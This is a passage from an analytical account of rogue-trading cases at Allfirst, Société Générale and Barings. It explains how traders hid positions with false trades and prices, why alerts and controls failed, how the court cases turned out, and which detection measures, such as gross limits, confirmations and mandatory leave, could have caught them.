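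A colleague who reviewed the bank's risks saw the problem in July 2000. She wrote "This is a failed procedure" in her notes and asked why the back office could not get the rates itself. The analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. In the spring of 2001 she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, Rusnak's main currencies, were not linked directly to Reuters. The bank switched to a safer procedure that October, but nobody checked whether Rusnak had changed any prices. AIB's experts later found that he had, and that he had apparently stopped around April 2001, when his colleagues obtained the file.

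Rusnak falsified his VaR in a similar way. The employee who was supposed to independently check it used a spreadsheet that took "holdover" trades, meaning trades made late in the day, from Rusnak's computer. Rusnak invented these trades to make his open position look smaller and never entered them in the bank's trading system. Anyone who had checked the next day's records would have found that they did not exist. AIB's staff later sampled 58 days and found holdover positions on 52 of them. Rusnak sometimes left the same one in place for three days in a row. The bank's systems showed that he rarely exceeded his VaR limit of $1.55 million, but he was actually far above it.

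Rusnak's fictitious options and holdover trades probably did more to hide his losses than the spreadsheet did. He had already lost $89.8 million by the end of 1999, before the spreadsheet existed, and more than half of the $691.2 million total came in 2001, when for most of the year he had stopped changing prices. The loss therefore can't all be blamed on Allfirst's decision to save $10,000. Repairing the price feed without investigating the person who had corrupted it was a greater mistake. The hidden loss was about $301 million at the end of 2000, so an investigation the following spring could have prevented much of the rest.

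### What separation has to cover

Allfirst's three separate offices gave less protection than they seemed to. They all reported to the same treasurer, who was responsible for both trading profits and risk control, and the middle office relied on files that Rusnak could edit. A bank therefore needs to trace where each figure in a limit calculation comes from, as well as who does the calculation. For a VaR limit, those figures include the list of trades and their prices, and a stop-loss also uses past results.

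A small office may not be able to afford three full departments, as Barings argued about Singapore, but Barings could have had somebody in London compare the margin file with the position reports, both of which it already received. Similarly, Allfirst could have bought the data feed.

Both cases support the rule that anyone subject to a limit must not write, filter or price the records used to check it. Leeson and Rusnak both recorded false trades. Leeson also filtered account 88888 out of the reports, and Rusnak supplied false prices. The rule still lets traders read the records, which they need to do to stay within their limits. Rusnak gave a sensible reason for wanting the exchange rates, but a copy he could not change would have been enough.

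## Checking recorded positions against outside evidence

A bank cannot keep traders away from its records entirely, because they are the first to know what they have bought and sold. At Société Générale, traders entered their own deals in a front-office system called Eliot, and the bank calculated their risk from the same data. Jérôme Kerviel used Eliot to enter false trades that offset his €49 billion of share index futures, so his desk seemed to be within its €125 million limit. To find trades like these, a bank has to compare its records with evidence the trader does not supply.

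### How €49 billion fitted under a €125 million limit

Kerviel, one of eight traders on his desk, mostly dealt in turbo warrants, options that end early if the price of a share or index crosses a set level. When a customer bought one, the bank bought the underlying asset to cover itself. From July 2007 he also bought turbos issued by competitors and sold futures against them. In both activities, purchases and sales should nearly cancel out, so it made sense to limit the desk's net position at the end of each day.

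The desk's manager checked that figure satisfactorily, according to Société Générale's inspectors, and still missed the fraud. The table shows how this can happen. The €49 billion is real, and the other figures are made up for illustration. Gross here means all purchases plus all sales.

| € million | Bought | Sold | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine business | 1,000 | 940 | +60 | 1,940 |
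| Hidden futures | 49,000 | 0 | +49,000 | 49,000 |
| What the bank really holds | 50,000 | 940 | +49,060 | 50,940 |
| Fictitious sales | 0 | 49,000 | −49,000 | 49,000 |
| What the system shows | 50,000 | 49,940 | +60 | 99,940 |

The system shows a net position of less than half the limit, while the real position is nearly 400 times the limit. If share prices fell by 1 percent, the system would show a loss of €600,000, but the bank would lose about €491 million.

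Gross figures are harder to falsify in this way, because every false sale that lowers the net position raises the gross one. Suppose the bank had also capped the gross position at €5 billion. The genuine business would have used €1.94 billion, leaving room for a hidden position of €1.53 billion and false sales of the same amount. The hidden position would still have been 12 times the net limit, but only about 3 percent of what Kerviel built up.

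But honest hedging also produces large gross positions. Arbitrage earns very little on each trade, so it sometimes needs large amounts, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The inspectors calculated that Kerviel and a colleague had traded futures worth €916 million against competitors' turbos in the second half of 2007, for a profit of about €5.5 million. A gross cap of €5 billion would have left ample room for that activity, though a busier desk might need much more.

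A gross limit also has to count trades before offsetting them. In the wheat example, the bank offset purchases and sales of the same contract before calculating the gross position, so a false sale of December contracts would have lowered the gross figure too. But a bank has to recognize offsets eventually, because a trader who buys and then sells the same future has closed the position. A better rule would let a trade reduce the recorded position only after somebody outside the bank has confirmed it. Under that rule, the system in the table would have shown a net position of €49,060 million.

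In January 2008, Société Générale had drafted but not circulated an update to its trading handbook, with instructions for managers to check gross as well as net positions every day. Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, told Nick Sawyer in *SG moves on from Kerviel* that the desk's measured sensitivity to the market had been "basically zero". He said the bank had designed its limits to manage risk, not to detect fraud. The bank introduced gross checks for this business after the loss.

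### Three kinds of false entry

The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that offset real positions and their gains or losses. On January 18, 2008, for example, Kerviel's portfolios contained 24 fictitious futures trades, 11 on the German DAX index and 13 on the Euro Stoxx index. Each false trade needed a feature that kept others from checking it until he could cancel it. He relied mainly on three such features, all of which also had honest uses.

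| Feature of the trade | Honest use | Check it held off | Time it gave him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start date weeks away | Agreeing a price now for a later deal | Confirmation with the counterparty | Until about five days before the start |
| ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank, as counterparty | Trades within the group | Confirmation, which internal trades did not need | Until the monthly comparison of the two companies' accounts |
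| A placeholder such as "pending" as counterparty | A counterparty that the bank has not yet registered | Transfer to the back office and the accounts | Until the middle office asked about it |

In 743 of the 947 trades, Kerviel entered a placeholder for the counterparty or left the field blank, though the inspectors thought a few of the blanks might be honest mistakes. Another 202 trades named a company within the group, and only two named an outside bank. He cancelled each trade before the time ran out and replaced it with another, often in a different product that a different team would check.

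Offsetting trades hide a position while it is open. After closing positions, Kerviel also had to hide the profits or losses they had made, so he entered 115 pairs of fictitious trades at false prices. On March 1, 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair created a loss of €22.7 million without changing his position, so it had no effect on the position limit. He again put off confirmation and settlement by giving the trades late start dates or naming ClickOptions, and cancelled them in time. For a few pairs recorded with outside counterparties, it also helped that no one checked whether the price was realistic.

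Fictitious trades hid both gains and losses in his main portfolio. In February 2007 the portfolio made about €45 million. Fictitious forwards, which are private agreements to trade later at a fixed price, removed €21.4 million of this, and fictitious SolarWorld trades removed another €22.6 million, leaving an official profit of €971,035. In March the portfolio lost €27.8 million, but the SolarWorld entries added €22.6 million and more fictitious forwards brought the official result to a profit of €1.4 million.

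The trader had reason to hide the profit, because a desk that was supposed to earn small margins could not explain a gain of €45 million. Anyone who looked for its source would have found the position.

Kerviel's third method was to enter provisions, which are manual corrections to the value the system calculates, made to account for errors in a pricing model. They normally amount to tens or hundreds of thousands of euros. The bank checked them only at the end of the month, so he could enter one and remove it before then. The inspectors found at least nine that were probably or certainly fraudulent. One, on November 7, 2007, took €345.4 million off his result and was gone the next day. The largest, on January 10, 2008, hid nearly €1.5 billion of profit from the previous year.

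Only trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the system did not stop traders from doing so. A middle-office assistant who was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel also entered seven provisions of more than €50 million and nearly 15 percent of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion and left the question to the courts. The courts held Kerviel alone criminally liable, according to Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016).

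### Asking the counterparty

Société Générale confirmed ordinary trades with the counterparty, so Kerviel worked hard to cancel his false trades before the bank checked them. He supplied the evidence himself for those he could not hide.

In early January 2008, Kerviel changed the counterparty of eight fictitious forwards from ClickOptions to an outside firm and sent the middle office a document setting out their terms. When accountants asked about the trades on January 16, the middle office replied that it had "received the confirmations" and that the entries were in order. The control staff had compared Kerviel's entries with documents he had forged, and the two matched after the staff resolved one inconsistency.

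He also forwarded seven forged emails that supposedly came from people at other firms. The inspectors searched the bank's email archive and found no trace of his having received any of them from those people. The last two forgeries dated from January 17 and 18, and a direct call to one of the supposed counterparties then revealed that the trades did not exist.

Barings' auditors had also accepted a forged confirmation. A confirmation is useful only if the bank gets it directly from the counterparty, using contact details that the trader did not provide. The bank should also ask for it soon after the trade. If it waits until five days before a start date that is weeks away, the trader can cancel the trade before the bank asks.

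Confirmation is less useful between two companies in the same group, because both may rely on the same records. The bank can compare their books instead. Société Générale did this monthly before the fraud and daily afterwards. Mustier expected the change to close the loophole.

### Comparing positions with the clearer's statement

Kerviel's real futures were on an exchange, so he could not hide them from the firm that cleared them, FIMAT Frankfurt, which was itself part of the Société Générale group. After the discovery, the inspectors identified the 24 fictitious trades of January 18 by comparing the net position in Eliot with the one in the outside record for each type of futures contract.

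The back office had been comparing records with FIMAT all along, but it used the accounting system, not Eliot. Trades with placeholder counterparties stayed in Eliot and never reached the accounts. The accounts and FIMAT's figures could agree and both be right while the Eliot figures the bank used to measure its limits were wrong. A check on a limit has to compare the outside record with the same figure that the limit uses. Other staff did look for differences between Eliot and the accounts, and some of the 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades came from those checks.

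FIMAT also sent a daily statement of the margin deposit required for each account, including one that belonged only to Kerviel's main trading centre. From April 2007 his trades made up an average of a quarter of the deposits that the equity derivatives division owed FIMAT Frankfurt, and up to 60 percent in early November. The team that received the statement had to make sure that the bank covered the total, but it never analysed the separate accounts and did not know that one of them belonged to Kerviel's centre.

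This comparison can also miss fraud. When the inspectors repeated it for December 31, 2007, the futures matched perfectly because Kerviel had closed his positions by then. Eight fictitious forwards remained on that date, but forwards are private contracts that do not appear on a clearer's statement, so the bank could expose them only through confirmation.

Honest errors in a bank's records can also make a false trade hard to notice. Four months after the discovery, the inspectors still could not reconcile Kerviel's share positions, because the bank's share records already contained so many discrepancies. A bank therefore has to clear up the harmless discrepancies before the comparison with outside evidence can reveal much.

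### Looking at cancelled trades

Cancelling a false trade removed the need to confirm it, but the cancellation left a record. Société Générale had no checks on cancelled or modified trades, or on trades with late start dates, placeholder counterparties or very large face values. The inspectors thought any of these checks would probably have revealed the fraud.

That may be a little optimistic. Mustier said that the equity derivatives business made a few hundred thousand trades a day, and that thousands of transactions could be cancelled in a day, often because somebody had added a missing detail. Kerviel made 947 fictitious trades over about two and a half years, or roughly one a day. Nobody could have found them by reading every cancellation. Mustier also warned that with too many alerts, staff "would not check anything thoroughly".

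A bank could make the task manageable by filtering for trades that were very large, named no outside counterparty and disappeared before confirmation, and then counting them for each trader across all products. Kerviel would probably have stood out, since 620 of the 947 were futures trades with a placeholder or no counterparty. When the inspectors searched the rest of the investment bank for similar patterns and for other signs, such as traders who rarely took holidays, they had to examine 315 people and found no other fraud of this kind. Most people such a search picks out will be honest, so the bank needs enough staff to question them and look at the trades.

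The inspectors also used cancellations to find suspicious portfolios. They recalculated a portfolio's risk for a past date using the records as they stood months later. The result should barely change unless the trader has since cancelled false sales, in which case the real position reappears. In the example above, the system would have shown €60 million on the day and €49,060 million in the later calculation.

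Each month, a bank can recalculate its past positions without the trades that were later cancelled, and it needs no outside help to do so. This check comes too late to prevent a quick loss, but Kerviel hid large positions for most of 2007, so it might well have exposed him before January 2008. A trader could evade it by never cancelling the false trades, but those trades would then reach confirmation or settlement.

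Mustier estimated that all the improvements to the bank's controls might cost €50 million, about 1 percent of what the fraud had cost.

### Did the bank know, and who should pay?

The bank sold Kerviel's futures between January 21 and 23, 2008, and lost €6.4 billion. His hidden trades had made €1.5 billion in 2007, so the overall loss came to €4.9 billion. Kerviel argued that his superiors had known what he was doing and that the bank should bear the loss.

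The bank's inspectors concluded that Kerviel's managers had tolerated smaller intraday bets that were outside his mandate, but knew neither the size of the hidden positions nor how he concealed them. The bank was judging itself and had a financial reason to appear blameless. The journalist Martine Orange reports in *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* that it had received a tax rebate that, on some experts' reading of the law, it could not claim if its own control failures had caused the loss. She also cites a working paper written for prosecutors in May 2008, which called it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct superior knew nothing after so many alerts. In the same paper, the head of surveillance at the Eurex exchange argued that the bank must have known about the positions because it had paid the margin calls.

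The margin payments are weaker evidence than they seem, because the back office made one combined payment each day for all the traders who used FIMAT Frankfurt. The inspectors could not find a clear link between these payments and Kerviel's trades before mid-January 2008. The bank had the information, but different staff handled the payments and the limit checks.

The bank argued that Kerviel would not have hidden his trades from people who already approved of them. He had told investigators, "I covered up the exposure", before he changed his defence. The concealment does not settle whether his managers approved, because a trader with a manager's secret approval would still have needed false trades to get past the risk department. But the positions were more than one and a half times the bank's capital, and it is hard to see why anybody in charge would have knowingly accepted them.

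The criminal courts found that the bank had not known. A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in 2012. According to a later ruling by the Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the breach of trust charge accused him of using the bank's resources beyond his authorised limit of €125 million and for purposes other than those he had accepted.

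The appeal court had also ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. In March 2014 the Cour de cassation confirmed the conviction but cancelled the damages. Le Club des juristes (2016), a French legal think tank, explains that it did so because the appeal court had recognised that the bank's own faults contributed to the fraud but ignored them when it set the amount. Société Générale complained that the ruling overturned a century-old principle that the victim of such a crime should receive full compensation.

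A court in Versailles decided the question again in September 2016. It put the loss at €4,915,610,154, declared Kerviel partly responsible and ordered him to pay €1 million. The judges found that the bank's faults played a "major and determining" role, and saw them as the result of management choices that put profit ahead of caution rather than as isolated slips. The €1 million is about 0.02 percent of the loss, but it is probably a poor measure of his share of the blame. In *Societe Generale's position following the ruling of the Versailles Court of appeal*, the bank called the sum realistic given his ability to pay.

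Société Générale said the ruling did not affect its tax position. The tax authorities apparently disagreed. *France Seek to Claw Back EUR2.2 Billion SocGen Tax Benefit* (Dow Jones Newswires, January 2018) relayed reports that they were trying to recover the rebate. The banking regulator had already fined the bank €4 million in 2008 for poor controls.

Kerviel also challenged his dismissal, and that case again depended on what the bank had known. French employers must begin disciplinary proceedings within two months of learning of misconduct. In June 2016 a labour court ruled that Société Générale had acted too late, because it had already seen breaches of the trading limit, and awarded him about €450,000. The Paris appeal court reversed this in December 2018, and the Cour de cassation upheld the reversal on March 17, 2021, holding that the criminal verdict had already established the bank's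 lack of knowledge. The bank's serious control failures made the fraud possible but did not make Kerviel's misconduct less serious.

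## Acting on warning signs

Société Générale's inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008, only one of which led to the discovery of the fraud. Each alert was an email exchange in which control staff had noticed an anomaly. The inspectors linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and thought that investigating these further could have exposed it. Another 25 were indirectly linked, because fraudulent trades were among the many that caused the anomaly, and 10 had no known link.

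### What closed the alerts

| What staff were checking | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud | What usually closed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limits and sudden jumps in risk | 25 | 2 | The figure returned to normal |
| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | An explanation or correction from Kerviel |
| Trades that did not pass properly to the back office | 10 | 9 | An explanation from Kerviel |
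| Large changes in accounting balances | 7 | 0 | Trading records that matched the balance |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | An explanation from Kerviel |
| The bank's results against those of its subsidiary ClickOptions | 5 | 5 | The answer that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and private options | 3 | 3 | A correction without proof |
| Possible losses if a counterparty failed | 2 | 2 | An explanation that nobody examined |
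| The clearer's records and broker fees | 2 | 2 | A promise to cancel the trade, and matching invoices |
| The capital the bank had to hold | 1 | 1 | A call to the supposed counterparty |

The market risk staff raised a third of the alerts. They blamed each excess on recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems, so they told Kerviel and his managers about it and made sure that it went away.

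Differences between two sets of records were much more revealing. They account for 32 of the alerts, including those from settlement and the clearer's records, and 30 of them were directly linked to the fraud. In January 2007, for example, accountants found a €7 million difference between the bank's results and ClickOptions'. By May they had found one of €242 million, and in June two more, of €1.1 billion and €500 million. They asked the operations division for an explanation, as the procedure required, but did not tell their own superiors.

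Some of the anomalies were strange as well as large. In May 2007 staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In July they found a trade that had been entered just before the system saved the day's records and had disappeared before reaching the back office, which left a €250 million difference in the results.

Telling a superior did not always help. In April 2007 the accounts and the trading results differed by €95 million, mostly because of three futures trades with no real counterparty. An accountant asked for proof and raised the matter at a committee meeting. The middle office informed the manager of Delta One (the group of desks that included Kerviel's) and that manager's superior, and wrote to them again in May. Kerviel's explanations were inconsistent, but neither manager reacted.

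### Why following the procedure was not enough

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow their procedures. The problem was that the procedures mostly required them to clear anomalies, which they could do without finding the cause.

In February 2007 the back office found a trade that did not match the clearer's records. The middle office emailed that the trade would be cancelled, and the back office was satisfied. But cancelling a trade removes the mismatch whether the trade was an honest mistake or fictitious. To find out which it was, the back office would have had to ask who was on the other side of the trade and then check with that firm.

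Staff handled the query about broker fees in much the same way. Kerviel himself asked in December 2007 why he owed €1.2 million in commissions. The amount surprised the operations staff, but their task was to check that it matched the invoices, and it did.

Kerviel's false trades also went to different teams. An employee who saw one odd trade could reasonably take it for a mistake, but probably not after seeing all 74 alerts together. FINRA's *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008), guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, warns that a trader can exploit reviews that are divided by product, and suggests that firms have a way to review everything one trader does.

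Staff had little time for extra questions because trading volumes had doubled in a year and the middle office was short of people throughout 2007. PwC, the accounting firm the bank hired to review its controls, found a "mismatch" between the control staff's resources and the amount of trading, as Davies reports in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* (2008).

Supervision was weak too. Kerviel had no direct manager from mid-January to the end of March 2007, and in March he approved the results of his own main trading account. By then his hidden futures position had reached about €5.5 billion. The manager who arrived in April had no trading experience and trusted the traders to answer questions about their own work.

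### How a capital calculation exposed Kerviel

On January 7, 2008, the bank's daily risk report showed so much exposure to one outside firm that the risk staff suspected an error. Kerviel had just named this firm as the counterparty of eight fictitious forwards. A support employee asked him about the exposure, and he gave an answer about put options that she later admitted she had not understood. On January 9 her colleague twice asked Kerviel to sort out the problem. Kerviel cancelled the trades that evening, the alert disappeared the next day, and the risk staff considered the matter closed.

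But on January 8 the back office had sent a copy of its records, still containing the eight trades, to the accountants who work out how much capital the bank must hold. On January 15 the accountants found that these trades added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends. They heard that Kerviel had cancelled the trades, but they still had to establish whether the trades counted at the end of December.

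Over the next few days, several people tried and failed to understand Kerviel's explanations. He falsely claimed that the accounting department had approved how he had recorded the trades. On January 17 he learned that the figure was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the firm. He then told a meeting that the real counterparty was a different firm, which brought the figure down to about €390 million. This solved the accountants' immediate problem, but it should have worried them more, since a trader should know who he traded with.

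The accountants asked for a signed contract or another document that the bank's lawyers had checked. On January 18 they also alerted someone in the trading division, who was surprised that the trades were so large and that the counterparty was a broker. He went to see Kerviel in person and kept asking about them. Kerviel sent him a forged email from the second firm. At a meeting of the trading division that evening, someone suggested calling the firm on Saturday. The call revealed that the trades did not exist.

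Twelve days had passed since the first alert, and Kerviel had been building his €49 billion position since January 2. A call to the first firm on January 8 would probably have stopped him while the position was smaller.

The bank was somewhat lucky, because a counterparty with a collateral agreement would have attracted less attention. But the accountants also had two advantages over the risk staff. They worked from a copy that Kerviel could not change, and they needed an explanation they could use in the accounts.

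### What Kerviel's managers could see

The 74 alerts came from control staff, but Kerviel's managers had evidence of their own. He declared trading profits of €43 million for 2007, six times as much as the year before. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from arbitrage on competitors' turbo warrants. The inspectors went through the trades one by one and could explain only about €3 million.

A manager could have made a rougher check in minutes. The desk earned about 0.6 percent on the amounts it traded in this business, so a profit of €25 million would have required trades worth more than €4 billion. The whole desk had traded only €916 million. Kerviel's profit was suspicious mainly because it was too large for the trading his mandate allowed. Comparing him with his colleagues would have been less useful, because 14 of the division's 143 traders had declared even larger profits from trading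 with the bank's money.

The cash in Kerviel's main trading account did not fit his mandate either. The account needed an average of about €1 billion from early June to late July 2007 and had a surplus of €1.3 billion at the end of the year. A similar account for German turbo warrants needed €110 million on average. In July the division's treasurer told the Delta One manager about two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's account, but the manager asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew them.

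These figures are easier to interpret in hindsight, because other Delta One accounts legitimately had balances of more than €1.3 billion, and a trader's cash balance also changes whenever the trader borrows money or buys shares. The bank's margin deposits were a clearer signal. In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to add more than €500 million in cash to them five times, compared with once in all of 2007. Nobody was responsible for noticing this, and the monthly breakdown of collateral costs by trading account went only to a manager five levels above Kerviel.

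Broker fees on his main account came to €6.2 million, or 28 percent of what the account earned. Most of this went to FIMAT, which began its own investigation in November 2007 because one of its desks was growing so fast. The investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but FIMAT's management thought it was too early, and the investigation was unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

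Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays. The Delta One manager raised this formally four times and accepted his explanation, which referred to his father's death. A considerate manager would have found it hard to press him, which is a good reason to make leave compulsory for everyone.

The exchange, Eurex, sent two letters about Kerviel's trading in November 2007. One question was about his purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The bank's compliance department passed on Kerviel's explanations and relied on his direct manager to verify them. The explanations did not fully answer the questions and contradicted Eurex about the direction of his trades. Eurex was wrong about the direction, which may have made his answers more convincing. The department offered a conference call, but Eurex did not respond. SIMEX had similarly accepted Barings' assurances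 13 years earlier.

### How many honest traders look suspicious

All these signs also occur among honest traders, who far outnumber rogues. Suppose a bank has 1,000 honest traders and one rogue, and uses a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest traders and misses 1 percent of rogues. The test will flag about ten honest traders and almost certainly the rogue, so a flagged trader has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the rogue. If the bank runs the test on 250 days a year, it can expect about 2,500 false alarms a year.

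Now suppose the bank has a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. Each of the ten honest traders flagged by the first test has only a 1 percent chance of failing the second, so the expected number of false alarms drops from 10 to 0.1. A trader who fails both tests has about a 91 percent chance of being the rogue.

Real signs are probably much less reliable, because a careful rogue can suppress some of them. In the next example, the bank watches for six independent signs, such as unexplained profit and refusal to take leave. Each sign appears in 1 percent of honest traders and 50 percent of rogues.

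| The bank investigates anyone who shows | Honest traders flagged out of 1,000 | Chance of catching the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 10 | 50% |
| Any of the six signs | 59 | 98% |
| Two particular signs together | 0.1 | 25% |
| Any two of the six signs | 1.5 | 89% |

Here, investigating anyone who shows two of the six signs is nearly as likely to catch the rogue as investigating every sign, and it produces about one fortieth as many false alarms.

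Real signs, however, are not fully independent. In a busy month, an honest trader may have high profits, large cash movements and high broker fees all at once. If a fifth of the honest traders who show one particular sign also show another, requiring both leaves two false alarms instead of the 0.1 expected if the signs were independent. The bank can reduce this overlap by comparing each figure with the level expected for the trader's mandate and volume of business. Combining different kinds of signs, such as unexplained profit and a late confirmation, also helps.

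There is little evidence on how often honest traders show these signs. Known rogue-trading cases cannot provide it, because something went wrong in all of them. Barings, for example, also had surprising profits, unexplained demands for cash and questions from an exchange, but we cannot infer from this how many honest desks had them. European supervisors cited earlier rogue-trading cases when they drew up their rules, but chose not to publish a detailed analysis of past losses, partly for confidentiality, according to CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010).

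Société Générale's search for other rogue traders gives a rough idea of how many honest people a real search can flag. Of the 315 people it examined without finding a similar fraud, 179 worked in the equity derivatives division, which had 1,365 employees, many of them not traders. The search therefore flagged 13 percent of the division, a far larger share of honest people than the tests in these examples flagged.

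How many false alarms a bank can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. It could not open 2,500 formal investigations a year, but that is about ten each working day, and a few employees could make ten phone calls a day to counterparties. The sensible first response to an alert is therefore a quick check that does not rely on the trader or involve accusing anyone.

### Two weeks away from the desk

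Mandatory leave is another check that a firm can apply without suspecting anyone. FINRA describes a typical policy of ten consecutive trading days, during which the trader may not enter the office or use the firm's systems. A trader who has to keep renewing false entries cannot do so while away, so the firm's ordinary checks should reveal them.

The policy works only if the firm enforces it. FINRA mentions a recent case in which a firm had such a rule but its trader had not taken the full leave for several years. It advises firms to grant exemptions only in unusual circumstances and to treat repeated requests for them as a warning sign.

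The European supervisors' committee, CEBS, also proposed two consecutive weeks of leave. Some respondents objected that this might conflict with national labour law. CEBS replied that a "desk holiday" would be enough, in which the employee may keep working but has no access to the front-office systems. This is a good compromise, since the leave is meant to interrupt any concealment, not to give the trader a rest.

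Two weeks away from work might still not have exposed all of Kerviel's false trades. If, just before leaving, he had entered a trade with a start date 30 days later, the bank would not have tried to confirm it until after his return. A false trade with ClickOptions could also have gone undetected until the next monthly comparison. Trades that named no real counterparty would have been harder to hide, because the middle office would have asked about them while he was away.

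A trader's leave has to last longer than a false trade can go unchecked. Two weeks is enough for a bank that confirms trades within a few days. The bank should also have somebody from another desk take over the trader's positions, because a close colleague or assistant might keep hiding the false trades.

### What supervisors asked for afterwards

FINRA published its guidance in April 2008, three months after the discovery. Besides the signs in Kerviel's case, it lists large unrealised profits on unsettled trades, overdue confirmations, trading outside a person's known expertise and repeated requests to relax a limit. It also recommends that firms keep monitoring details from the people they monitor, and change the monitoring when somebody moves from the back office to a trading desk.

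FINRA insists that firms act on unauthorised trading even when it is profitable. Firms often find it hard to tell at first whether suspicious trades are making or losing money, and a firm that rewards the profits encourages more unauthorised trading. Kerviel's hidden trades were still well in profit three weeks before the bank took its loss.

The European guidelines followed in October 2010. Their 17 principles, which MFSA reproduces, include limits on the face value of positions and warnings to management about suspicious trades. Under the principles, control staff should also have the skill, authority and incentive to challenge traders effectively. Some respondents objected to the part on incentives because they feared that people would report fewer problems if reports could affect their pay. CEBS left banks to find ways to offset this risk.

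The guidelines appear to be still in force. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS, states in *Applicability of the Guidelines of the Committee of European Banking Supervisors* that its predecessor's guidelines apply unless expressly repealed. The EBA referred to that statement in April 2024 when asked specifically about the trading guidelines.

Putting such rules into practice takes time. Four months after the discovery, PwC called Société Générale's progress "mixed", according to Davies. The new controls on the face value of trades did not yet work properly throughout the bank, and technical problems had delayed some margin checks.

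More recent guidance tries to deal with alerts that staff close too easily. FMSB's *Front Office Supervision of Wholesale Traded Markets* (2025), voluntary guidance from an industry body, suggests looking for links between separate data sets, such as missed approvals, annual leave and unexplained weekends at the office. It also suggests reviewing whether supervisors reached the right decision, as well as whether they followed the right steps. A bank could do this for closed alerts by picking a few each month, including some that staff considered trivial, and having someone not involved call the counterparties.

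## Stopping small breaches from growing

Small breaches of a limit are usually harmless, which makes them hard to take seriously, but some enormous losses began with one. In July 2005, two and a half years before Kerviel's €49 billion position, his manager found him holding about €10 million of unhedged shares, reprimanded him and took no further action. The simplest way for such a position to grow is for the trader to lose money and take a bigger risk to win it back.

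### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a trader bets on a fair coin, starting with a stake of 1 unit. The trader doubles the stake after each loss and goes back to 1 after a win. Three losses in a row cost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, and winning the fourth bet brings in 8. Whenever the win comes, the trader finishes the sequence 1 unit ahead.

| Bet | Stake | Result if the trader wins | Result if the trader loses | Chance of losing every bet so far |
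|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | −3 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | −7 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 8 | +1 | −15 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 16 | +1 | −31 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 512 | +1 | −1,023 | 1 in 1,024 |

A trader with capital of 1,023 units can afford ten bets, so ten straight losses ruin the trader. On average, for each sequence that loses 1,023 units, 1,023 sequences gain 1 unit each. The average profit is therefore zero, as it would be without doubling. But the trader has a 91 percent chance of gaining on 100 sequences in a row, and a manager who sees that will probably think the trader is very good.

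Now suppose the bank caps the stake at 8 units. After four losses the trader would need to bet 16, which the cap forbids, so the sequence ends with a loss of 15. The average profit is still zero, but losses are now smaller and more frequent. The chance of getting through 100 sequences without a loss drops to about 0.2 percent, so the bank can soon judge the trader from actual losses.

In a market, a trader can double the position instead of the stake. If the trader holds 1 contract, then 2, 4 and 8, and the price falls by one point each time, the loss is also 15 units. A cap of 8 contracts does not hold the loss at 15, because the trader still has the 8 contracts and loses another 8 units if the price falls another point. The bank also needs a stop-loss that closes the position whether or not the trader agrees.

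VaR gives little warning of this strategy because it measures only what today's position might lose. A doubler's position is usually small, and the danger is that the trader will increase it after losing.

### Did Leeson double?

In a passage of his memoir quoted by Brown and Steenbeek, Leeson describes "doubling up and doubling up" to win back his losses in 1993. That July the market rose and turned a £6 million loss into a profit, and until October he always recovered what he had lost. His bosses saw only the false profits he reported, and Peter Baring, the bank's chairman, concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business".

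A memoir is weak evidence, so Brown and Steenbeek looked for doubling in market data. Their first test used the total number of Nikkei futures traded in Singapore each day. If a very large trader was doubling, trading should have increased on the day after he lost money. Leeson lost when Japanese shares fell and when government bonds rose, so they estimated his gains and losses by subtracting the change in bond futures prices from the change in Nikkei futures prices. They analysed days after gains and days after losses separately, in three periods of about 75 trading days.

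From November 1994 until the collapse, each percentage point of loss on this measure was followed by a statistically significant increase of about 4,400 contracts the next day, compared with a base of about 25,800. The estimate for the previous four months was about 4,000 contracts, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The same test on government bond futures showed no sign of doubling, although Leeson was losing money on those too.

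The Nikkei result fits a trader doubling his bets after losses, but it has other possible explanations. The Kobe earthquake fell in the middle of the key period, and afterwards prices dropped and average daily trading in Singapore rose from about 20,000 contracts to 35,000. Trading also seemed to increase after gains, by about 3,200 contracts per percentage point, though that estimate was not statistically significant. Some of the pattern may come from people trading more after any big price move. The data cover everyone in the market, and Brown and Steenbeek conclude only that "someone, probably Leeson" was doubling.

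Their second test is more convincing because it used Leeson's own positions, which the Singapore inspectors had listed for each day from late January to late February 1995. His net position grew as his losses grew, a relationship significant at the 1 percent level. He made only modest sales, and only when he was ahead of where he had stood on January 26. A trader who kept buying in a falling market would also show larger positions as his losses grew, but would have no reason to wait for a gain before selling. Still, the test covers a single month, when Leeson was already desperate. It supports the view that he kept adding to losing positions, but provides little evidence on whether he literally doubled them.

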